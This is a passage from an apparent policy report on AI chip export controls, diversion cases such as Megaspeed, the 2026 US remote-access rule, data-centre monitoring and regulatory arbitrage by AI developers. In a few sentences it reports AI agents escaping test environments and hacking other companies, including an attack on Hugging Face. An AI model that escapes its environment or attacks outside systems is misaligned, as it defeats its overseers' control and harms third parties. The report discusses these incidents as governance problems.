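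The check does not identify the person using the chip. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made this point to Asian journalists on 1 December 2026, saying that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question" (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

### The Khan network in Dubai

The UAE has been through a similar dispute over nuclear technology. From the 1980s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold Iran, North Korea and Libya the technology for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. His network ordered and received goods through companies in Dubai, so manufacturers elsewhere saw only an ordinary customer in a busy port. Its main organiser there, B.S.A. Tahir, was a Sri Lankan businessman who also ran a computer firm.

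In October 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. Italian authorities searched the ship at Taranto and found thousands of the parts. A Malaysian factory had made them for a company in Dubai, and its managers later said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Khan's network also reached Switzerland, where a court later convicted three members of a family of engineers who had worked for it.

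In February 2007, when the UAE had no general export control law, the US Commerce Department proposed a new category of "destinations of diversion concern", whose members would face tighter licensing. Most observers thought the UAE was the target. Later that year the UAE passed a federal law that let its officials stop exports, re-exports and goods in transit on security grounds, and the Commerce Department never put any country in the category.

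In 2009 the UAE signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. It agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its own territory, the two ways to make material for a bomb, and in return it could buy American nuclear equipment and fuel. It also accepted wider inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A South Korean consortium built its four reactors at Barakah.

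The precedent suggests that a trading hub can stop being a haven within a few years if it faces a credible threat and has something to gain. But the nuclear bargain was easier to enforce than a bargain over chips would be, because the UAE promised not to have any enrichment plants, which are large installations. Data centres are also large, but the UAE very much wants them, and its promise concerns who logs in to them.

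### Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of its chip revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips are used there, according to 2025 statistics cited by Tham (2026) in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Similarly, Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 shows that it billed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, while shipments there made up less than 2 per cent.

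The gap is not evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia assigned revenue to the place where it sent the invoice, and many international companies buy through Singapore while the goods go straight to data centres elsewhere. After the US tightened its rules, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters that most of these chips never enter Singapore. But buying this way makes diversion harder to spot, because the office that pays for a chip may be thousands of kilometres from the building that receives it.

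On 27 February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about who would end up with servers made by Dell and Supermicro. Officials believed the servers contained Nvidia chips. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the following week that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Prosecutors later put the value of the transactions at about US$390 million.

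The charge was fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but does punish companies that lie to get around them. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) sets out this position. Prosecutors therefore need a false statement, such as a forged end-user declaration. They could not charge a company that rented its chips to a Chinese customer without lying to anyone.

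Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in Washington in June 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These figures are rough because nobody counts smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist relied heavily on public reporting and had to judge how much smuggling had gone unreported. Their range runs from a minor problem to enough chips to train several frontier models. The estimate covers all routes into China, so it doesn't show how many chips passed through Singapore.

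### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the largest case under investigation. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became the biggest buyer of Nvidia chips in south-east Asia, according to Bloomberg. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025 (Liang 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). At roughly US$35,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 130,000 chips. This would nearly match the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024, so it matters a great deal where Megaspeed's chips went.

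American investigators opened a case in 2024. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that in May 2025 they had asked Nvidia for its sales records, and that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In June American agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments call its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

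Singapore's police and customs had started their own inquiry in February 2025 into whether the company had made false declarations when it bought servers. They did not find enough evidence of an offence. They gave Huang a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore, Tham reports. Investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained of receiving only limited American help.

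The most suggestive physical evidence comes from Indonesia, where officials searched the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary after a request from the FBI and found unused server racks without chips, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). The empty racks suggest that chips meant for the site were never installed there, but they don't show where the chips are. Malaysia's trade ministry has been checking whether chips that entered the country have left it.

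On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. American firms now need a licence to supply them, which officials will normally refuse. One of the six is a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" that the seven would be involved in diversion but did not find that any had occurred.

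Much of the case remains allegation. Ang reports an allegation that more than US$7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips went to Chinese firms through Megaspeed's subsidiaries, but no court has tested that figure. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The joint American statement referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" and announced no charges against the company. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them over a network, the company might have broken no American rule before November 2026, depending on what it told its suppliers.

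American enforcement has also been inconsistent. Megaspeed was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. The US had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singaporean officials could fairly ask why they should be stricter with Chinese firms than Washington is.

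### The UAE's bargain for chips

G42's break with its Chinese suppliers gave the UAE something to offer the United States. In April 2024 Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Both companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and the use of the technology.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped most countries, including Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE, at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with ways for approved companies to get more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for an AI campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. G42 would build it and American companies would run much of it, starting with a project for OpenAI.

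In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. A Saudi company, Humain, received the same allowance. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 35,000 would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity. The full campus could hold about 2.5 million such chips. The US therefore kept most of its leverage, since each expansion needs another decision.

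Washington loosened its chip export policy further in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, if the exporter met certain conditions. In November it formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, which removed the threat of a national cap on the UAE. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the withdrawal also restored an older licence requirement for several groups of countries, one of which has long included the UAE.

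Supporters of the sales argue that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that American firms should supply them before Huawei does. They also say the campus will give American developers electricity that they struggle to get at home. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed fears of smuggling, saying that the servers stand eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can easily count them.

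Critics reply that counting racks does not prevent remote access, and that the UAE still has close ties to China. They also worry about storing frontier model weights in a country whose intelligence services answer to its ruling family. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42 and MGX, the state-backed fund that made a US$2 billion investment in 2025 using a cryptocurrency issued by a Trump family business. Both governments deny any connection between the investment and the chip deal, but the overlap makes it harder to trust that officials judged the security conditions on their merits.

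Sacks has a good argument that chips are unlikely to be re-exported from a guarded campus, but a much weaker one that customers won't misuse them. In the UAE, the risk of misuse depends on who operates the chips. Microsoft has its reputation and American licences to protect, so the chips it runs in Abu Dhabi are probably safer from Chinese users than those G42 rents out.

### The American rule of November 2026

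On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced an interim rule, effective 19 November, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get round its controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, so Chinese officials in those talks deal with a department that helped write the rule.

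The rule has two main parts. The first requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will give a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China. The same applies to computing power for companies whose ultimate parent is based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Hong Kong counts as China here. The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exemption for American companies.

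BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would need a little over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese developer that kept below the limit could still run models for customers and do smaller experiments, but it could not train a competitive frontier model in a reasonable time.

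A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts renting Chinese firms more computing power than the threshold. Morrison Foerster note that operators must add up the computing power in "linked" data centres, which are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. A data centre already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future restrictions. BIS will decide on licences case by case and is accepting public comments until 19 January.

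Companies may still provide computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or videos on social networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats these systems as less of a security threat. The exemption probably matters to large Chinese internet companies with customers in south-east Asia. Compliance will be difficult to check because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

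Chips for the five named countries need no licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore with much less paperwork than a Singaporean operator such as Singtel. If Microsoft rented computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies, the other part of the rule would still apply.

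The US export control bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Its 2007 proposal on diversion was similar, but the 2026 rule names the countries and has already taken effect.

The rules affect the four jurisdictions very differently. Hong Kong cannot act as a middleman in computing power because its companies count as Chinese. The UAE keeps a licence requirement it already had. Switzerland is not on the list of five, but a Swiss data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese firm needs a licence like any other. Singapore's position has changed most, because it now needs American permission for its own companies' chips despite being a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

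The threshold also allows more joint testing than one might expect given the politics. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B fits on a single server with eight H200s, whose combined score is about 1 per cent of the limit. Chinese and American testers could rent such a server in Singapore without triggering the remote access rule, as long as the data centre's other Chinese customers did not use up the allowance.

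### Singapore's response

Singapore has offered reassurance and asked for details. On 17 November its trade and digital ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, told an event in Silicon Valley that the important question was how to provide "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. Stan adds, citing Semafor, that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had put off listing Singapore several times until his department came under criticism over Megaspeed.

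Wong said Singapore could help American officials check how companies there use advanced chips. He was more worried about the chips that Singapore's own companies and data centres need than about those only invoiced there. Teo then met Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements to keep Singapore supplied.

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it has offered to allow inspections. If it lets American agents in whenever they have a concern, companies that break those controls have little to gain from operating there. The June 2025 check at Megaspeed was an early example. But companies can move servers faster than two governments can arrange a visit, and inspecting an office in Singapore reveals little about servers in Malaysia or Indonesia. Singapore would need similar arrangements with its neighbours.

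Two weeks after the listing, Helberg told journalists that the US wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" and that trustworthy buyers would keep their access to American technology. He praised Singapore's cooperation, although the US had just listed it among the countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. These positions are compatible if the listing is meant to push Singapore to write a strict standard, with continued access as the reward. The US treated the UAE in much the same way between 2007 and 2009.

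### Data centres as safety monitors

Neither government appears to have published what a trusted data centre would have to do. To meet the American concern, an operator would at least have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, keep track of its chips, and record how much computing power each customer uses. Regulators concerned with safety could use the same records.

Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H200s for 60 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their rated speed, for a total of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The operator could calculate this from its billing records without seeing the customer's data, and could tell a regulator that somebody may have trained a model large enough to need testing. The regulator could then ask the developer for its test results. If two governments had agreed to limit very large training runs, they could look for undeclared ones in the same way.

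Operators could also help in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators needed records of what the agents had done. An operator with an agreed procedure could preserve such records and cut off a customer's machines at a government's request. This would remove much of the delay from an incident channel, because a warning from Washington or Beijing would reach somebody who could act on it.

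Billing records have limits as evidence. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while traffic from serving users rises and falls with the time of day, but a customer could disguise one as the other. A developer could also divide its work among unconnected providers, each of which would see only a modest order. To detect this, regulators would need to combine records from several companies. Customers would object to a government office knowing how much computing power every firm was buying, because training schedules are trade secrets.

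### Whether an American standard could serve China

A standard that Singapore writes to satisfy Washington would exist largely to keep Chinese companies away from large amounts of computing power. Few Chinese developers would then train models in the data centres that met the standard, so its records would cover American, European and other Asian developers but miss most Chinese ones. Those records would be no use for checking a US–China agreement. Beijing might also see any safety reporting attached to the standard as a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies.

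Chinese officials have already objected to a much smaller measure. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring advanced chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had "backdoors", which Nvidia denied. Chinese authorities have since encouraged companies to use domestic chips, and a developer training on Huawei hardware in China has no reason to care about the American standard.

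But Beijing has accepted American inspections when its companies stood to lose more without them, as it did with the audit files in Hong Kong. In October 2022 the Commerce Department warned that it could blacklist foreign companies if their governments prevented it from checking how they used American goods. China's commerce ministry allowed the checks, and in December the department took about two dozen Chinese organisations off its list of unverified buyers. If the department granted licences to some Chinese customers under the new rule, those customers might accept monitoring in exchange for computing power. The monitoring would reach only companies that wanted American chips badly enough to accept it, and its success would depend on Washington approving some licences.

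The UAE made its promise about uranium enrichment to the United States, but the IAEA, whose members include both the US and China, inspects its nuclear sites. No international body inspects data centres, so an Emirati or Singaporean operator would report to the US alone, or to a national regulator that the US had approved.

Singapore could make the arrangement more acceptable to China by separating the rules for measuring a data centre's computing power from the rules on who may rent it. Engineers could write standards for counting chips, recording use and reporting incidents through the International Organization for Standardization, where Chinese experts already take part, while each government kept its own rules on customers. A Chinese operator could then adopt the standards in a data centre that used Huawei chips and served only Chinese developers, and Singapore's experts could check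 compliance. Beijing would have some reason to support the standards, since it could also use them to check American developers. Washington would have less reason to do so, because the standards would not help keep Nvidia's chips out of Chinese hands.

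## Choosing a jurisdiction for its weaker rules

A company that can't get chips where it is based can relocate, and a developer that dislikes a government's safety rules can try to do the same. Whether this regulatory arbitrage is profitable depends partly on whether the savings on compliance exceed the combined cost of the move, the profit lost from any market the company gives up, and the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

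### A worked example

Suppose a developer in Paris has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and spends €10 million a year complying with the AI Act. It moves to a country with no such law, stops complying and keeps its EU customers. The highest fine the Act allows, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would be €60 million. Moving therefore saves money on average only if the chance of that fine in any year is below one in six, or about 17 per cent, because at that chance the expected penalty equals the €10 million saved.

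That figure changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly saving | Cost if fined | Moving pays if the yearly chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €10m | €60m | 17% |
| Maximum fine; the move costs €30m, spread over ten years | €7m | €60m | 12% |
| Fine at a third of the maximum | €10m | €20m | 50% |
| Maximum fine, plus a year's exclusion from the EU market | €10m | €160m | 6% |

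The last row assumes a profit margin of 25 per cent, which gives the developer €100 million a year in profit from European sales. Giving up those sales would remove the risk of a fine, but the developer would lose €100 million a year to save €10 million. Withdrawing would make sense only if its annual European sales were below €40 million.

Some developers have withheld products from the EU. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, and Tencent has excluded the EU from the licences of some of its Hunyuan models. Both companies give these models away, so they lost few sales.

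The developer in the example saves money by breaking the law, which it could also have done in Paris. Moving helps only if it makes a fine less likely or harder to collect, for instance by putting staff and records out of reach. The Act limits that advantage because, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, withholding documents or refusing access to a model can itself lead to a fine.

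### Rules that apply across borders

The AI Act applies to some conduct outside the EU. Article 2 covers foreign developers who sell models in the EU, as well as AI systems run abroad if their output is used in the EU. A Singaporean company that ranks job applicants for a German employer comes under the Act even if its software never leaves Singapore.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the Act, notes that some commentators see these provisions as an attempt to stop developers from relocating to avoid the Act. It also cites research arguing that the Act's computing thresholds are easy to game. Keeping a training run just under a threshold would cost a company much less than moving to another continent.

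The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion covers a laboratory in Paris as well as one in Abu Dhabi, so the Paris laboratory gains little under the Act by moving its early research there.

The Commission may soon have to decide how far the exclusion goes. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other companies. In October, lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If an agent's escape onto the public internet counts as a test in real-world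 conditions, developers could have to answer to the Commission for it wherever the test began. Otherwise, oversight of such tests will depend mostly on local law, and the choice of location will matter much more.

Whether AI training infringes copyright already depends on where it happens. Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for computational analysis, including commercial AI training, without the owner's permission. In 2025 Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped a claim in the English High Court that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by training an image generator, partly because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The EU tried to close this gap by requiring anyone who sells a general-purpose model there to have a policy for respecting European copyright, even if they trained it elsewhere.

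Uber's self-driving car program is the clearest case of a company moving AI tests to a place with lighter rules. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber cars because Uber refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor had welcomed the company. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's tests, and federal investigators listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing cause.

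### Frontier developers have threatened to leave

No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or its training to another country to escape AI safety rules, though several have warned that it could happen. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to places with little oversight, and describes industry testimony about founders leaving for Dubai. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

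*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the companies that rent out computing power, treats relocation to places with weaker rules as a risk that governments should reduce by aligning their regulations. It points out that a developer can send its computing work abroad without moving its business. American developers have begun to do so in Abu Dhabi, but they are seeking electricity and capital.

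The lack of a known case of a developer moving to escape strict rules is only weak evidence that such rules would not drive developers away. Most American developers already work under light rules, and the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026. A frontier developer would also pay more to move than the invented company in the example, because it would have to persuade hundreds of well-paid researchers to go with it. A start-up with 20 employees could leave much more easily.

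### Manus and the move to Singapore

A number of Chinese-founded companies have moved to Singapore, though usually to escape rules on investment, trade and technology transfer. Tatlow and Feng's *Explained* describes "Singapore washing", the practice of registering there to obscure where a company's owners and money come from. Other companies move openly. The fashion retailer Shein has its headquarters in Singapore, but it still sought Beijing's approval to list in London, and the plan stalled without that approval.

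The AI company Manus went furthest in cutting its Chinese ties. Its founders built it in Wuhan and Beijing, and in March 2025 they launched an agent that could write software or research a market with little supervision. Chinese state media celebrated the company as the next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the law firm O’Melveny. Manus ran its agent on Western language models instead of training its own, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did not sell their models in China.

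In July 2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices, moved its core staff to Singapore and re-incorporated its parent company there. Crellin explains that these moves let the company get around US restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on the capital and intellectual property that AI start-ups could send abroad.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Meta paid about US$2 billion, said that no Chinese ownership would remain, and closed the deal before the end of the month. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess the acquisition, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind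 its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition on national security grounds and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the country's 2021 investment review rules. O'Melveny adds that China had never before used those rules to reverse a closed deal.

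Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* observes that the Manus acquisition appeared to take place outside China, because the buyer was a Delaware company and the seller's public face was a Singaporean one, Butterfly Effect. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) refers to the "Manus acquisition project" without naming a legal entity. O'Melveny reads the word "project" as a sign that officials were looking past the company's registration to the Chinese business behind it.

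China's rules on technology exports and data transfers don't allow a regulator to reverse a change of ownership. Its merger law does, but the regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning. The investment review rules that officials chose required neither, which made them quick to use but makes it hard for other companies to predict what Beijing will block next.

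Meta replied that the purchase complied fully with the law. A court in Singapore had no obvious reason to enforce the Chinese order, but two founders were in China, and Meta risked losing revenue from advertisers based there, which had come to about US$18 billion in 2024, much more than the start-up was worth. From the beginning of June, Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

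Early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, then planned to buy Manus back for US$2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have largely reversed its move. On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete some of the data users had generated since the day of the sale, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirmed that its original founders were running it by early September.

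Yuyuan Tantian insisted in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that the order did not ban AI companies from going abroad. Chinese founders in Singapore seem to partly agree. For *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, Lim and Loo (2026) interviewed advisers and entrepreneurs just before new Chinese rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. The rules extend official supervision over the whole life of an overseas investment and link it to national security for the first time. Most interviewees expected slower deals and more paperwork, but thought companies would keep coming to Singapore.

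The rules that Manus escaped and the order it later faced did not concern the safety of its agent. The case still matters for safety because it shows that a government can enforce its orders on a company that has moved to Singapore, if it cares enough and has leverage over the company's people or its buyer. China could use the same leverage to enforce a safety commitment on Chinese developers abroad, though this would be harder with a company whose founders had no family, staff or business left in China.

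### American developers' own bans

Developers can also use their contracts to set rules that apply abroad. Anthropic already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies were reaching its models through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025 it barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region where Anthropic doesn't sell (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Its stated reasons included the risk of Chinese state pressure and the use of its models to train competitors.

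OpenAI and Google have both confirmed that they supply AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The sales are legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

In Hong Kong, a user's location can matter more than the employer's nationality. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that JPMorgan removed Anthropic's Claude from the models its Hong Kong staff may use because of the wording of Anthropic's terms, and that Goldman Sachs had done the same in April. In the summer of 2026, an American bank's employees in Hong Kong could not use Claude at work, while Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore could buy OpenAI's models. A developer's terms can exclude some customers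 in a jurisdiction with weaker rules, but a Chinese company in Singapore can buy from whichever American supplier has the loosest terms.

### How Swiss bank secrecy ended

Governments have closed a much larger haven before, in Swiss banking. A 1934 Swiss law made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' affairs. Switzerland helped foreign tax authorities in cases of fraud, such as forged documents, but did not count simply failing to declare an account as fraud, so foreigners could hide money there with little risk.

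In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, who had worked for the Swiss bank UBS, told American investigators how the bank helped clients evade tax. In February 2009 UBS admitted its part in the scheme, paid US$780 million and gave up the names of about 250 clients. Switzerland later agreed to hand over details of some 4,450 accounts.

UBS was vulnerable because it had a large American business. Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest private bank, had no branch in the US and took on clients who were leaving UBS. But it needed an account at an American branch of another bank to move dollars, and in 2012 US prosecutors seized more than US$16 million from that account. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed after 272 years.

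The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, made the threat permanent. A foreign bank that doesn't report its American customers loses 30 per cent of certain payments from the US, including dividends and interest. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common standard under which tax authorities automatically send each other account data every year. Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the UAE all made their first exchanges in 2018. The US never adopted the standard, and it sends other countries less information than it demands from them.

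Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied the treaties that tax havens signed from 2009 onwards, under which they had to hand over data only when asked. A typical treaty cut the deposits that residents of the other country held in the haven by about 11 per cent, but most of that money moved to havens with fewer treaties. Automatic exchange of data seems to have worked better. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found in 2020 that it reduced such deposits in offshore centres by 11.5 per cent, with some signs that money had moved to the US. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore wealth still equalled about a tenth of world GDP, but that only a quarter of it escaped tax, down from nearly all of it in the past.

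Some of the remaining gaps are in the UAE. The OECD standard covers bank accounts but not houses, and Zucman and colleagues estimated that foreigners owned at least US$146 billion of property in Dubai in 2020.

### The UAE on the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. The US, China, Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong are all members, and the UAE takes part through the Gulf Cooperation Council. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of places whose controls are too weak. Banks elsewhere check payments to and from those places more closely.

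The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put the UAE on its grey list in March 2022. Emirati officials agreed to prosecute more money launderers, identify the real owners of companies and act on more bank reports. Inspectors visited in January 2024, and the FATF took the UAE off the list the next month.

Grey-listing seems to have worked on the UAE more through embarrassment than lost business. A 2021 IMF study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Yet foreign direct investment in the UAE rose from about US$23 billion in 2022 to US$31 billion in 2023, perhaps helped by Russians moving their money there. A financial centre that wants business from large Western banks has reasons to care about the list even while investment is rising.

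An AI version would list places that let developers train frontier models without any oversight, and chip sellers and cloud companies would check customers there more carefully. The banking cases suggest it would need leverage like that of the US over Swiss banks, which gave way because they could not do without dollars. The nearest equivalents for AI are American chips and European customers. The US used its leverage over Swiss banks to protect its own tax revenue, but it opposes strict AI rules abroad and has little reason to punish a country for not having them.

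### Telling an experiment from a haven

Many people think small jurisdictions should have lighter rules. Nobody knows yet which AI rules work, and a country of six million people can try one and drop it more easily than the EU can amend a statute. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for such trials in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

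In 2016 Britain's financial regulator opened a "sandbox" in which companies could try new products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and Singapore and Hong Kong soon opened their own. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies in the British scheme raised about 15 per cent more capital after they entered it. The extra capital benefited the companies, but it doesn't show that the regulator learned anything.

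Light rules in one country can harm customers in others. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, partly because the Bahamas had a new licensing law. When it collapsed in November 2022, about US$8 billion belonging to customers around the world was missing. In June 2025, Singapore's central bank told crypto companies that were based there but served only foreigners to get a licence or stop, and said it would seldom grant one.

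These cases suggest a practical test for exemptions. The first condition, from Brandeis, is that the people who bear the risk should live under the government that allowed it. That government should also see the results and share them, and the exemption should have an end date.

| Case | Who bore the risk | Who saw the results | When the exemption ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| British sandbox | A limited number of customers, mostly British | The regulator | After a test of about six months |
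| Uber in Arizona | Arizona's road users | Mainly Uber | After a death |
| FTX in the Bahamas | Customers worldwide | Hardly anyone outside the company | After the collapse |
| Swiss bank secrecy | Foreign taxpayers | Nobody outside the banks | After foreign prosecutions |

A six-month trial of a chatbot in a Singaporean clinic, supervised by the health ministry, would be acceptable because bad advice would harm patients who can complain to the government that approved it. Testing a frontier model that can find flaws in widely used software would also put people in other countries at risk, since an agent that escapes in Dubai could attack a hospital in Lyon. A small country could still host such a test if the governments of those countries had agreed to the safeguards beforehand and could have the model shut down.

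## Pressure on the four jurisdictions to take sides

A small jurisdiction that hosts a risky test or a difficult meeting for rival powers has to stay on working terms with all of them. Hong Kong, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE need something from the United States, China and the European Union, and any of the three can punish them for not taking sides.

### How a power makes neutrality expensive

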